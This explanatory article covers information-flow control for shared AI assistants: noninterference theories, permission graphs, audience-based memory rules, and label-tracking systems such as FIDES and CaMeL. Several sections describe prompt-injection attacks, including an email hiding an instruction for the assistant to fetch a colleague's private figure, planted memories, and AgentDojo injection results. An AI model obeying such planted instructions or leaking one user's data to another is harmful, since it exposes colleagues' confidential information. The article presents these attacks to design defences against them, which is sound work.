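Even with the origin attached, a missing arrow from Ben to Ana could mean that nothing from Ben may reach Ana, or that it may reach her only through Chen. Security researchers have a separate theory for each meaning, and the two theories have confusingly similar names.

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) studies the permissive meaning, called intransitive noninterference. Its main example is a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. Message bodies go from the private side through an encryption unit, and headers, which the network has to read, go through a bypass. The private side necessarily affects the network side, and the policy requires only that it do so through one of these two components. In the graph, arrows run from the private side to each component and from each component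 to the network, but no arrow runs directly from the private side to the network.

Ordinary noninterference rules out sending encrypted messages, so Rushby used a weaker test from earlier work by Haigh and Young. To check what Ana may learn, a tester deletes Ben's actions unless a chain of later actions connects them to her along the arrows. If Ben enters the price and Chen then does something, the tester keeps Ben's action, and the system passes even if Ana sees the price. If Chen does nothing afterwards, the tester deletes Ben's action, and the system passes only if Ana's view stays the same.

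This suits a policy in which Chen reviews information before it goes further. But the test checks only that Chen acted, not what Chen passed on. Rushby noted that specifying what the intermediate components must do is a separate problem. If Chen passes information on unwittingly, as with the staffing plan, the permissive definition gives Ben no protection.

Lu and Zhang (2020) defined the strict version, nontransitive noninterference, in *Nontransitive Security Types for Coarse-grained Information Flow Control*. C(d) contains destination d and every source with an arrow to d. Whenever two starting states agree on all data from C(d) and the program finishes from both, d must end up with the same data. Since C(Ana) = {Ana, Chen}, changing only Ben's price must not change what Ana receives, whatever Chen does in between.

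Rushby had considered the strict reading and found little use for it. If A may affect B and B may affect C, but A may not affect C by any route, then B must consist of two parts isolated from each other, one that receives from A and one that sends to C. Rushby argued that it would be more natural to draw these parts as two nodes. *Unwinding Conditional Noninterference* (2010) viewed such policies more favourably, arguing that Goguen and Meseguer's original definition does not have to be transitive and can express stricter requirements than the intransitive version.

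The sealed parts are useful in an assistant because one account can hold notes from different people. Chen's account contains notes that came from Ben and notes that Chen wrote. The software can keep them apart by recording each note's origin, so Chen doesn't need two accounts.

### Turning arrows into sets

A nontransitive policy needs no special software, because Ahmadpanah and colleagues proved that it can always be translated into an ordinary lattice whose labels are sets of sources. Incoming data gets a label containing only its source. When a program combines data, the result's label is the union of their labels. Data may leave for destination d if its label is contained in C(d).

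- Ben's price: {Ben}
- Staffing plan that uses it: {Ben, Chen}
- Allowed for Chen: C(Chen) = {Ben, Chen}, so the plan may go to Chen.
- Allowed for Ana: C(Ana) = {Ana, Chen}, so the plan may not go to Ana.

The reader sets of the classical theory lead to the same decision. Ben's arrows make his readers {Ben, Chen}, Chen's arrows make Chen's readers {Ana, Chen}, and the intersection is {Chen}. When someone adds or removes an arrow, the system has to recalculate any stored reader set it affects, but source sets remain correct because they describe only where the text came from.

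With 50 sources there are more than a thousand trillion possible sets, but the software doesn't have to list them because it can compare sets as they arise. For tools that need a complete list, Ahmadpanah and colleagues describe a smaller lattice that grows at most with the square of the number of sources but has less detailed labels. They tested the full translation on four small Java programs using an existing analyser. The analyser found the forbidden flows, including one in which a bank's client program wrote a log entry only when a customer's balance was positive, and it accepted the corrected programs. It needs source code, so for an assistant it could check the surrounding software but not the text the model writes.

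### How many decisions

A firm with 50 people has 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of people. If the policy distinguishes six types of information, that makes 14,700 decisions, not counting those about files or tools. At ten seconds each, they would take about 41 hours, and many would be out of date before the last was made.

Groups reduce the number of decisions. Five departments have 25 ordered pairs, counting flows within a department, and six types of information bring the total to 150 decisions. Rules for groups are less precise, since one that suits most engineers may be wrong for Ben. The firm also has to decide what someone in two groups may read. Allowing everything either group may read is convenient, but it can bring together facts that the firm meant to keep apart.

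Roles designed to control editing are a poor guide to information flow. The workspaces in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) have owners, stewards and viewers. Viewers cannot change the original workspace, but they can ask the model about its contents and the underlying data. If Ana made Ben a viewer of a salary workspace, he could not change the figures but could ask the model what they were.

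A still simpler policy gives each stored item one flag. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, mark each item as private to the agent that wrote it or shared with other agents. If the flag is missing or malformed, the item is private. In 450 trials with everything private, no item reached another agent. A permission graph should also deny access by default, so that a missing arrow means no access. But a single flag cannot express that Chen may read the price and Ana may not, and Lum and Zhang's flag separates agents rather than people. Their system looks up each person's memories by a user identifier. During development, using the agent's own identifier instead mixed different users' data. A policy about people therefore also requires the software to identify correctly who is asking.

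### Arrows for types of information

Most people tell a colleague some things and not others. Nissenbaum (2004) argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that privacy depends on whether a flow of information follows the norms of its setting. In the usual form of the theory, a norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared.

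Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a doctor who may share a patient's symptoms or family history with other doctors to help with a diagnosis, but not the patient's name. A single arrow from the doctor to the other doctors would also permit sharing the name, so the graph needs one arrow for symptoms, another for family history, and none for the name.

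Ben's appointment contains at least two types of information. Ana may need to know that he is away on Thursday morning, but she does not need to know why. The policy can let the assistant share his availability with Ana but discuss the medical reason only with Ben. It can also set conditions, such as letting the assistant share the client's price with Ana only while she is preparing a contract.

Assigning the types is the difficult part. "Ben is at the hospital until eleven" contains both his availability and the reason for it, so the software would have to split or rewrite the sentence before sending any of it to Ana. *AIM* (2026) describes a memory service that uses a language model to extract facts and classify them as private or shared. This saves users work, but a misclassified fact will go to the wrong people even if the graph is correct. Using fewer types makes classification easier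 but the policy cruder. A reasonable start is to give separate types only to information whose permitted recipients differ.

### Permissions copied from files

Many existing file permissions are too wide, so a firm that copies them into the graph to avoid making thousands of decisions would give some people too much access. Schafer (2026), in *Why businesses need to revisit Microsoft 365 permissions before rolling out Copilot*, explains that access given for a project can outlast the project, and that responsibility for shared files changes as people move between jobs. The firm may not notice, because nothing visibly goes wrong.

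An assistant makes such mistakes easier to find. Ben may have had permission to open an old salary spreadsheet for years without knowing it existed. Once an assistant searches everything he may open, he can come across the spreadsheet by asking an ordinary question about the project budget. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but that security experts consider the risk real because employees can be allowed to see so much. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, called the lack of guardrails at Copilot's launch staggering and described Copilot as wandering across SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing documents.

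Many organisations have not thoroughly reviewed permissions before deploying AI tools. The software company Syskit surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers in the United States and Britain. According to Schafer, 76% said their organisations had deployed or tried AI tools that read Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions first, a figure Poireault (2026) also reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, describes a survey by the company CoreView in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot because it might expose confidential data. Both companies sell tools for managing Microsoft 365 and benefit from concern about the problem, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

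Even accurate file permissions cover only part of the policy. As Zhou and Zhang note in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it on. A firm can use file permissions as an upper limit, so that the assistant sends a file's contents to someone only if that person may open the file and the graph also has an arrow for that type of information. An outdated file permission alone would then not let the assistant share the file's contents.

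### Facts that concern two people

The source of a fact may not be the person with the most at stake. Suppose Chen writes a note saying that Ben will work fewer hours from March to look after a parent. If permissions depend only on the source, Chen's arrows determine who may read the note, and Ben has no say even though it is about his family.

The firm could also count the subject as a source, so that the note has the set {Ben, Chen} and needs an arrow from each of them. This resembles Myers and Liskov's labels, in which every owner has to accept a reader. It gives Ben a veto, which is reasonable for family matters but less so for a complaint about his conduct. If either person could instead release the note alone, Chen could still tell everyone. The policy should therefore set the rule by type of information. For example, it could require both people to agree for health and family matters,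 and let Ana's department decide for formal complaints.

A client whose email is in Ben's mailbox has no account in which to draw arrows, so the firm has to choose for them. A sensible default is to let the email's text go only to people who received the original message.

### Delegation and revocation

Before going on leave, Ana may ask Ben to handle a staffing request. Ben needs some of Ana's permissions, but not permission to read every salary. An assistant also delegates when it passes work to another agent or an outside service. Zhou and Zhang point out that processing a document with an outside service discloses the document to that service, so the service needs its own arrow in the graph even if the finished report never leaves the firm.

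Delegated permission should only become narrower as it is passed on. Some of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey enforce this with cryptographic tokens. An agent can add restrictions to a token before handing it on but cannot remove any. This stops a second agent from getting more authority than the first had. It does not ensure that the first token was narrow enough, and in some of the systems a language model chooses that token's scope.

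When a permission ends, its arrow has to be removed from the graph. This is simple when the arrow is the only route, but a contractor might have access through two projects. VERA, one of the surveyed systems, keeps access to a shared agent as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains. Under that rule, ending the first project would leave the contractor with access through the second, which Ana may not have intended.

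Removing an arrow does not remove information that has already passed along it. Suppose the policy lets Ben's information go to Chen in January. In February the firm removes that arrow and adds one from Chen to Ana. The policy never let Ben's information go to Ana, and the two arrows never existed at the same time. But if Chen's notes still contain the price, it can reach her. *The Anatomy and Facets of Dynamic Policies* (2015) calls this a time-transitive flow. It may be acceptable if Chen's role was to remove sensitive details, but may not be if Chen only happened to hold the data. Checking the price's origin against the February graph would block this flow, because there is still no arrow from Ben to Ana.

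The order of events also matters. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) analyses a policy that can withdraw a person's permission to write. In one example, someone loses write access to a file before passing on information from another file, so the forbidden flow never happens. If the firm removes Chen's access to the team's notes before the assistant copies the price there, the price stays out of the notes. If it removes access later, it also has to find the copies, because saved results can remain after access to their source ends. Changing the graph cannot undo what Ana has already read.

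### A graph that changes over time

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for several users and agents whose permissions change over time. At each time t, one graph connects users to the agents they may call, and another connects agents to the resources they may use, such as databases. Both graphs contain access arrows, which show who may use what, not where data may go.

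Each stored piece of memory m keeps a permanent record of the user who contributed it, the agents that helped produce it, A(m), the resources they used, R(m), and the time. When agent a works for user u, it may read m if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t).

A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may call at time t, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent a may use at that time. An agent can read a memory for a user only if the user currently has access to every agent that helped create it and the agent currently has access to every resource used to create it. If the firm removes an agent's access to the personnel database, that agent can no longer read old memories that drew on the database. A rule that checked permissions only when the system created a memory would leave them readable.

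Like the isolation rule, this formula requires every recorded origin to pass, but it does not use the contributing user's name. Suppose Ben tells a scheduling agent about his appointment, and the agent uses no database. The memory has one agent and no resources, so Ana meets both conditions if she may call the same agent. Ben's protection comes from a separate division of memories into private ones, which only their contributor may see, and shared ones. In the experiments, a language model also rewrote text before storage, under instructions to redact, anonymise or paraphrase it. Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the model may sometimes fail to follow the policy. An arrow between users, checked against the contributor's name, would protect Ben regardless of how well the model follows those instructions.

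They ran three experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the first, five users with full permissions asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memory reduced calls to the article collections by up to 61% compared with separate memories. Average accuracy stayed above 90%. The second used 200 invented business queries and four job roles with different permissions. Partial sharing again reduced calls, but the queries had no reference answers, so the experiment did not measure accuracy.

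The third experiment tested what happens when permissions change. Five users repeatedly asked the same 100 science questions while the researchers added access until the graph had all 25 possible arrows, then gradually removed it. Accuracy rose as access was added and fell as it was removed, and the logs showed that users reached only the agents and resources they were permitted to use at the time. The fall suggests that old memories stopped supplying answers once access ended, because otherwise accuracy would have stayed high. Neither the logs nor the accuracy scores show whether one user's private remark could appear in another user's answer.

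## Checking permissions before text reaches the model

The simplest way to enforce a policy is to withhold from the model any text that someone in the current audience is not allowed to read. The software checks permissions while it assembles the context, so the model does not have to decide what to keep secret, which models do unreliably.

This method can achieve the probabilistic noninterference that strict labelling aims for. If the software leaves out the planned salary, the model receives the same context whatever the salary is, so the probability of each reply does not change. This holds for any model. It fails if the salary affects the context by another route, such as a budget note based on it, or if the model learned the salary in training or can fetch it with a tool.

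### Writing to someone else

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, by Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), proposes a rule of this kind for company assistants. Text may enter the context only if everyone involved in the interaction may read it. In the paper's main example, Alice asks an email assistant to draft a reply to Bob, and the assistant searches her mailbox and files for useful passages. Ordinary access control checks only Alice's permissions. Under the participant-aware rule, Bob must also have permission to read each passage, and so must Charlie if Bob copied him in.

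The same problem arises in shared documents. If Alice asks the assistant to improve a paragraph, it may draw on her private files, and Bob will see the result when he next opens the document. The software therefore has to check the permissions of everyone who can read the document, including people who have never edited it.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that filters and human review cannot give the same guarantee. Bob can hide an instruction in his email for the assistant to look up a figure in Alice's files. A filter on incoming text cannot reliably identify this as an attack, because Alice's manager might ask for the same figure in the same words, and whether the request is an attack depends on who is asking. A filter on outgoing text may also fail, because a harmless-looking reply can contain a private figure in a form that neither the filter nor Alice detects.

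These defences still reduce the number of leaks. Bhatt and colleagues give a worked example of an attack but don't measure how often the defences fail, so a firm can't use their work to estimate how much risk its filters leave. Their own guarantee depends on file permissions, which often give too many people access.

### The audience rule

Files come with access lists, but remarks in a conversation do not. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, takes the list from the conversation itself. When the assistant records a memory, the software sets its reader set to the people present, as reported by the messaging service. Write V for the current audience and Aud(m) for the reader set of memory m. The memory may enter the context only if

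V ⊆ Aud(m).

Liu's assistant has one owner, who belongs to every reader set. The rule also works at Ana's firm, where nobody may read everything. Three people can form seven audiences, and the table applies the rule to each.

| Current audience | Salary | Appointment | Calendar | Price | Facts admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {Ana} | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| {Ben} | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
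| {Chen} | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| {Ana, Ben} | no | no | yes | no | 1 |
| {Ana, Chen} | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| {Ben, Chen} | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| {Ana, Ben, Chen} | no | no | yes | no | 1 |

The rule allows 14 of the 28 combinations of fact and audience, and the full group gets only the calendar. A fact with n readers is available to 2ⁿ − 1 audiences, one for every non-empty group of its readers, so the four facts give 3 + 1 + 7 + 3 = 14 combinations.

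If the assistant prepares a summary overnight while nobody is present, V is the empty set. The empty set is a subset of every reader set, so the rule would admit all four facts. This can't happen in Liu's system because the owner always counts as present, but the firm's software would have to treat the people who will later read the summary as the audience.

Liu proves four properties of the rule:

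1. *No memory reaches anyone outside its reader set.* If the software admits m, then V ⊆ Aud(m), so everyone in V belongs to Aud(m).
2. *A smaller audience can use at least as much as a larger one.* Suppose V₁ ⊆ V₂ and the software admits m for V₂. Then V₁ ⊆ V₂ ⊆ Aud(m), so it also admits m for V₁. Ben can therefore use anything from a group conversation when he later talks to the assistant alone.
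3. *If the software cannot tell who is present, it admits only public memories.* It sets V to U, the set of all participants. U ⊆ Aud(m) holds only when Aud(m) = U, which is the definition of a public memory.
4. *Planted text cannot widen its own reader set.* The software sets the reader set to A, the members of the conversation where the text appeared, whatever the text says. By the first property, the text can enter a context only if V ⊆ A.

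The third property depends on how the software defines "everyone". If U contained only Ana, Ben and Chen, the calendar would count as public, and the assistant could use it in a channel where it had failed to identify a visitor. A sequel, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026), avoids this by adding an anonymous participant to U. This participant represents anyone the software cannot identify and belongs only to the reader sets of public memories. The assistant would then not use the calendar in that channel.

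The software also has to identify people correctly. One person may have an email address, a chat account and a phone number, and the software must link all three to that person. If it links Ben's phone number to Ana, the rule will let Ben see the salary whenever he writes from his phone.

The fourth property protects confidentiality but not integrity. If Ben posts a false delivery date in the team channel, the assistant can still repeat it to Ana and Chen.

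Liu tested the first system on 79 synthetic scenarios, including attempts to pry, inconsistent lists of participants and planted memories. Liu inspected the context before the model answered and found all the permitted facts and no forbidden ones. The software also fell back to public memories in all 16 scenarios that called for it. These results are some evidence that the software applied the rule correctly, but the absence of forbidden facts does not measure resistance to attack, because a correct subset test cannot admit one. The baseline had no such test, so it was bound to include them.

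A separate audit covered every path from storage to the context. It found that the rule could not check summaries that combined facts from several conversations without recording where each fact came from. The software withholds these summaries from everyone except the owner.

### Separate stores, filters and re-checks

Many assistants keep everyone's memories in one pool and search it for text similar to the request, which can return another person's entry. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, describe experiments called MemLeak, in which Mudgal and colleagues traced leaks between synthetic users to this kind of search. Any one of three changes could block the leak:

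- keeping each user's entries in a separate store
- filtering the search by each entry's owner
- checking the owner of each returned entry before the model sees it

Without such a control, exposure can be very common. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studied an assistant that stored notes with users' login credentials. In the main setup, 84.7% of the applications a task required had another user's credential among the five notes the assistant retrieved. This figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6% across 54 configurations. Only separating the store by user eliminated the exposure.

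Separate stores are easy to reason about but can take a lot of resources to run. *RedMem-Store* (2026) explains that each store needs its own indexes, log and settings. A pooled store avoids this duplication but scatters each user's entries among everyone else's.

Separation also prevents useful sharing. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) tested an agent for medical records and found that separation removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved. The paper's own method removed only 2.0%, but it is meant to stop planted records from causing wrong actions. It lets other users' text reach the model and checks the tool calls that follow, so the result doesn't show that a firm could keep secrets while losing only 2% of those memories.

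Several users can share a data store if every route to the data filters records by owner. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) reports that a system called AgentMemory failed a test of isolation between users. A later bug report found that its shared search path omitted a filter. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found a similar gap in a commercial service. When an agent fetched a record by its identifier, the service checked only which customer owned it, so the agent could read another group's record even though the service's rules prohibited it. The operators fixed this in May 2026.

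The filter also depends on correct owner tags. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes software that extracted a fact from Alice's note about a meeting and stored it without an owner. The software treated facts without owners as shared, so Bob's search returned Alice's fact. The developers found the bug before it exposed any outside user's data and fixed it with one line of code that copied the owner from the original note.

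A re-check just before the model call can catch some of these mistakes, but it may leave the model with too little text. If a search returns 20 entries and Ben isn't allowed to read any of them, he gets nothing, even if the twenty-first was the one he needed. Filtering entries by permission before ranking them avoids this.

In the follow-up paper, Liu compared these approaches on 10,000 generated conversation histories. Liu measured recall, the share of needed and permitted memories that appeared in the top five results.

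| Method | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Audience check before ranking | 97.2% |
| Audience re-check of the top 20 results | 97.2% |
| Separate store for each session | 74.0% |
| No check | 67.4% |

Searching without a check also put forbidden items into 82% of contexts. It had lower recall because similar facts about other people took up places in the top five. The re-check did as well as the earlier check because the histories never contained enough competing facts to fill all 20 results. All the histories came from one generator, and the search ranked results by keywords, so the differences may be larger or smaller in real use.

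Even a filtered search may not achieve exact noninterference. Many search programs give more weight to words that are rare in the whole collection, so a hidden entry can change the order of the permitted ones, which affects the text the model receives. Liu notes that preventing this would require separate word statistics for each audience.

The MemLeak defences check who owns an entry, which is enough in a private session but not in a group, where Ben can read an answer based on Chen's notes. The firm therefore needs to check that everyone who will see the answer is allowed to read each entry used to write it. It can do this when searching and again just before calling the model, in case an entry bypassed the first check.

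### Models trained on private documents

A context filter cannot remove what a model learned in training. Companies sometimes fine-tune a model, or train it further on their own documents, to teach it their terms and style. The model may later repeat or paraphrase a confidential passage from those documents. Bhatt and colleagues argue that removing names, adding noise or filtering replies may reduce this risk but cannot eliminate it. Under their rule, a person may use a fine-tuned model only with permission to read every document used to fine-tune it.

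If an administrator has already chosen the users, the software applies the audience rule and includes a document in the training data only if all of them are allowed to read it. Choosing the users and documents together is harder. Training on everything might produce a model that nobody is allowed to use, while training only on documents open to the whole company might leave out the useful ones.

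Bhatt and colleagues represent the problem as a graph that connects each document to the users, or groups of users, who may read it. A safe choice is a biclique, a set of documents and a set of users who may each read all of those documents. One way to balance the two sets is to find the biclique with the most connections, but this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

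They use a shortcut that tries each distinct access list in turn. It collects every document that all the users on the list may read, adds any other users who may read all of those documents, and multiplies the number of users by the number of documents. It keeps the combination with the highest product. Treating the firm's four facts as documents gives:

| Starting access list | Documents | Users | Product |
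|---|---|---|---|
| {Ana, Chen} | salary, calendar | Ana, Chen | 4 |
| {Ben, Chen} | calendar, price | Ben, Chen | 4 |
| {Ben} | appointment, calendar, price | Ben | 3 |
| {Ana, Ben, Chen} | calendar | Ana, Ben, Chen | 3 |

The first two combinations tie, so the firm has to decide which model would be more useful. The shortcut can also miss the best answer. If Chen shares each of ten documents with a different colleague, the largest biclique is Chen with all ten documents. But no document has an access list containing only Chen, so the shortcut finds ten pairs of users with one document each. The shortcut works better in companies where a few access lists cover most documents. Microsoft offers an initial version in Copilot Tuning, a service that lets organisations fine-tune models on their own data.

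The rule becomes awkward when permissions change. If Chen loses access to one training document, Chen has to stop using the whole fine-tuned model, because the firm cannot filter out that document's influence. Everyone in a conversation must have permission to use the model, so if Bob works outside the firm, the assistant has to switch to a general model.

An earlier design avoids building a separate model for each group. In *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) divide the training data into security domains, such as code repositories, and train a small additional module, called an expert, on each domain. For each request, the software activates only the experts for domains the user may access. With 20 repositories, this design needs one shared base model and 20 experts, whereas a separate model for every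 combination of m domains could require 2ᵐ models, or more than a million for 20 repositories.

Tiwari and colleagues adapt noninterference to training data. Let a be the set of domains a user may access, and let D and D′ be two versions of the training data that are the same in every domain in a. For every request x, models trained on D and D′ must give the same probabilities for every output:

D =ₐ D′ implies M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x).

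The parts of the system that select and combine experts must also follow this rule. If the method for choosing experts were trained on all the data, its choices could reveal something about a forbidden domain.

In tests on the language models GPT-2 and OPT, the design reduced perplexity by 38% on ordinary writing and by 44% to 62% on code, compared with a model trained only on public data. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Running the experts in parallel added at most 1.9% to response time. The tested models are small by current standards, and a firm that rents a model from a provider usually cannot change its architecture.

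For a group, the software could set *a* to the domains that everyone present may access. Chen could then use the personnel expert when alone, but not after Ben joined. Copilot Tuning produces a model for one chosen set of users, so adding Ben to the conversation could require a different model.

### What the check blocks needlessly

The audience rule can block facts that everyone present already knows. Suppose Ana and Chen each tell the assistant privately that the office is moving. It stores one memory with the reader set {Ana} and another with {Chen}. When they talk to the assistant together, it can use neither. Liu accepts this unnecessary block because an automatic fix would require the software to decide that the two memories contain the same fact, and a mistake could cause a leak. In the sequel, people can grant a specific audience access to a specific memory, but the system does not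 merge audiences. If the assistant can use a memory with Ana alone and with Chen alone, it still cannot use it when they are together until someone grants the pair access.

Blocking a whole item can also withhold a harmless part of it, such as the time of Ben's appointment. Similarly, if Alice asks the assistant to offer a client some meeting times but the client can't open her calendar, the software has to keep the calendar from the model, even though Alice wants to share her free times. Storing availability separately from the details would solve both problems.

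Adding people to an audience can never make more text available, so an assistant in a company-wide channel may have little text it can use. Its refusals also must not reveal that something exists. When Liu's software looks up an entry directly, it gives the same "not found" response whether the entry is missing or forbidden.

### When someone joins midway

Suppose Ana and Chen discuss hiring in a private channel. The assistant quotes the planned salary, and Chen then adds Ben to the channel. A new search now returns only the calendar, but the message history still contains the salary, so the software has to check the history too. If the earlier messages have the reader set {Ana, Chen}, the audience rule removes them, and the assistant continues without them.

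Some chat services show old messages to new members. Ben can then read the salary himself, so hiding those messages from the model doesn't keep it from him. The software could let the model use any message that the service shows to everyone now in the channel. It should not do the same for tool results, which the model read but the channel never displayed. For example, the assistant may have opened the whole salary file to quote one figure.

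When new members can see a channel's history, a reply posted today may also reach someone who joins next month. The software can check only current members when it posts the reply. Whoever adds a new member later is sharing the channel's history with that person, and the service could warn them before they add anyone.

Ben might also join while the model is writing. Liu's later system fixes the list of viewers just before each call to the model and repeats the check for every retry. A change during a call takes effect only from the next call, so the assistant could write a reply for Ana and Chen and post it after Ben arrives. The firm can prevent most such cases by checking the member list again before posting and discarding the reply if anyone has joined.

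When someone loses access, Liu's method removes that person from every stored reader set and grant, though Liu did not test this. Lin and colleagues propose testing three versions of the same project, in which a collaborator keeps access, loses it, or loses it and later regains it. The third would be difficult for Liu's method because the software does not add a returning collaborator back to the old reader sets. That person would presumably need new permission for the memories they used to share.

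### When the user consents

Bhatt and colleagues allow one exception to the participant-aware rule. If Alice reviews drafts before the assistant sends them, the assistant may ask for her consent to use text that Bob isn't permitted to read. If it sends messages without review, it must leave that text out. The exception is useful because people often write to someone to share information the recipient cannot look up.

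But once Alice consents, the private text enters the same context as Bob's email and any instructions hidden in it. She may let the assistant use a project report because Bob needs the delivery date, and the draft may also include the revenue figure in a form she doesn't notice. Her review is then the only protection left, and Bhatt and colleagues themselves argue that human review can miss such a leak.

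Getting Alice's permission before the model reads the report is still safer than having her approve a finished draft, because she can see which document the assistant would use. She should agree only if she would be willing to send Bob the whole document. The software can make this decision easier by requesting permission for a short passage instead of an entire file.

Alice may not have the authority to share the information, in which case the assistant would have to ask the information's owner, as under Myers and Liskov's rule. Alice might also start approving requests without reading them, because an outside recipient has permission to read very little of her mailbox and many drafts would therefore require her consent.

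## Tracking labels through the model and its tools

A context filter protects private text by withholding it, so it can't help when the task needs that text. Suppose Ben privately asks the assistant to find an hour for the design review and invite Ana and Chen. The assistant has to read Ben's appointments, which only he may see, and then write to Ana and Chen. The software therefore has to let private data into the context and control where the results can go.

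### The safe rule

The safest way to label a model's output is to combine the labels of everything in its context. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) starts from this rule because software cannot follow labels precisely through a language model. When the labels are reader sets, the output may go only to people who may read everything in the context. Ben's request then runs as follows, assuming he doesn't mind the others knowing he made it.

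| Step | Reader set of the new text | Reader set of the whole context |
|---|---|---|
| Ben asks for an hour for the review | {Ana, Ben, Chen} | {Ana, Ben, Chen} |
| The assistant reads the office calendar | {Ana, Ben, Chen} | {Ana, Ben, Chen} |
| It reads Ben's appointments | {Ben} | {Ben} |
| It writes an invitation for Thursday at two | {Ben} | {Ben} |
| It tries to invite Ana and Chen | The software blocks the call | {Ben} |

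The rule blocks the invitation, even though it contains only a day and a time, because the choice of time can reveal something about Ben. The model may have chosen the afternoon because Ben is away in the morning. If the office calendar shows everyone free on Thursday morning, Ana can guess that Ben has something private then. The invitation depends on the secret only slightly, but the rule treats it like a message that quotes the appointment.

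The rule also causes label creep. If Ben next asks the assistant to send everyone the list of meeting rooms, the software blocks that message too. The designs below mostly prevent label creep, but in all of them the invitation stays blocked until someone with authority over the appointments releases Ben's free times. Some other systems estimate which inputs influenced an output and use only those inputs' labels, which is less restrictive but also less certain.

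### Keeping private values out of the conversation

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, hides some data from the model that plans the work so that the whole conversation doesn't become restricted. When a tool returns text with a stricter label than the conversation's, the software stores the text as a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name, such as `#appointments_0`, and the conversation keeps its label. The software can do this field by field, so the model might see an email's date but not its body.

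The planning model can still use a hidden value in two ways. It can name the variable in a tool call, and the software then inserts the value and checks its own label against the recipients. It can also send a question about the variable to a second, quarantined model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the combined label of everything used to produce it. This division of work between two models comes from an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison.

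In the scheduling task, the quarantined model compares the calendar with `#appointments_0` and stores a suitable time in `#slot_0`. That variable has the reader set {Ben}, so the software still blocks the invitation. But the conversation keeps the reader set {Ana, Ben, Chen}, so the assistant can send everyone the list of rooms.

Sometimes the planning model needs a value to choose its next step. It can open the variable, which puts the text in the conversation and makes the conversation's label more restrictive, or it can query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. FIDES can record the type of answer in the label, so a policy may allow a yes-or-no answer to go where free text may not. Each answer releases a little information, and the releases add up, as with Ben's questions about the budget.

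FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. Take one particular sequence of tool calls and let g be the change it makes to the stored data. If two starting states d₁ and d₂ agree on all public data, written d₁ =_L d₂, then explicit secrecy requires

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂).

A given sequence of calls therefore cannot copy a secret to a public place. But implicit flows remain possible, because the secret may determine which sequence the assistant chooses. Costa and colleagues accept this because noninterference, which would rule out these flows, would essentially forbid the assistant from using any tool that may write public data after using one that may read private data. Their proof assumes the model always gives the same reply to the same input, and it does not cover side channels such as timing.

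FIDES was tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and chat tasks with prompt injections hidden in the data. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks, and none succeeded with the checks on. Under the same checks, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's, or 16 points higher with OpenAI's o1 model. On travel tasks, however, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o, compared with the ordinary agent's 73%, partly because the model handled variables badly. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

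These results are weaker evidence about privacy between colleagues. In the tests, FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential, so the experiment didn't measure how many useful tasks an assistant could finish while hiding Ben's appointments or Ana's salary figures.

### Writing the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), has the planning model write a program before the assistant reads any data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes the parts. A privileged model turns the user's request into a plan, a quarantined model without tools processes untrusted text, and an interpreter runs the plan and checks each tool call. According to Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, the interpreter attaches to each value a record of where it came from and who may receive it.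 For Ben's request, a simplified program might be:

```
office = read_calendar()
busy   = read_appointments("Ben")
slot   = first_free(office, busy)
send_message(["Ana", "Chen"], office.rooms)
send_invitation(["Ana", "Chen"], slot)
```

The interpreter allows the message about rooms, even though the program has already read Ben's appointments, because the list came only from the calendar. It blocks the invitation because `slot` also depends on `busy`. Ordinary code shows which values go into which results, so the interpreter can be more precise than a rule that gives everything a model writes the same label.

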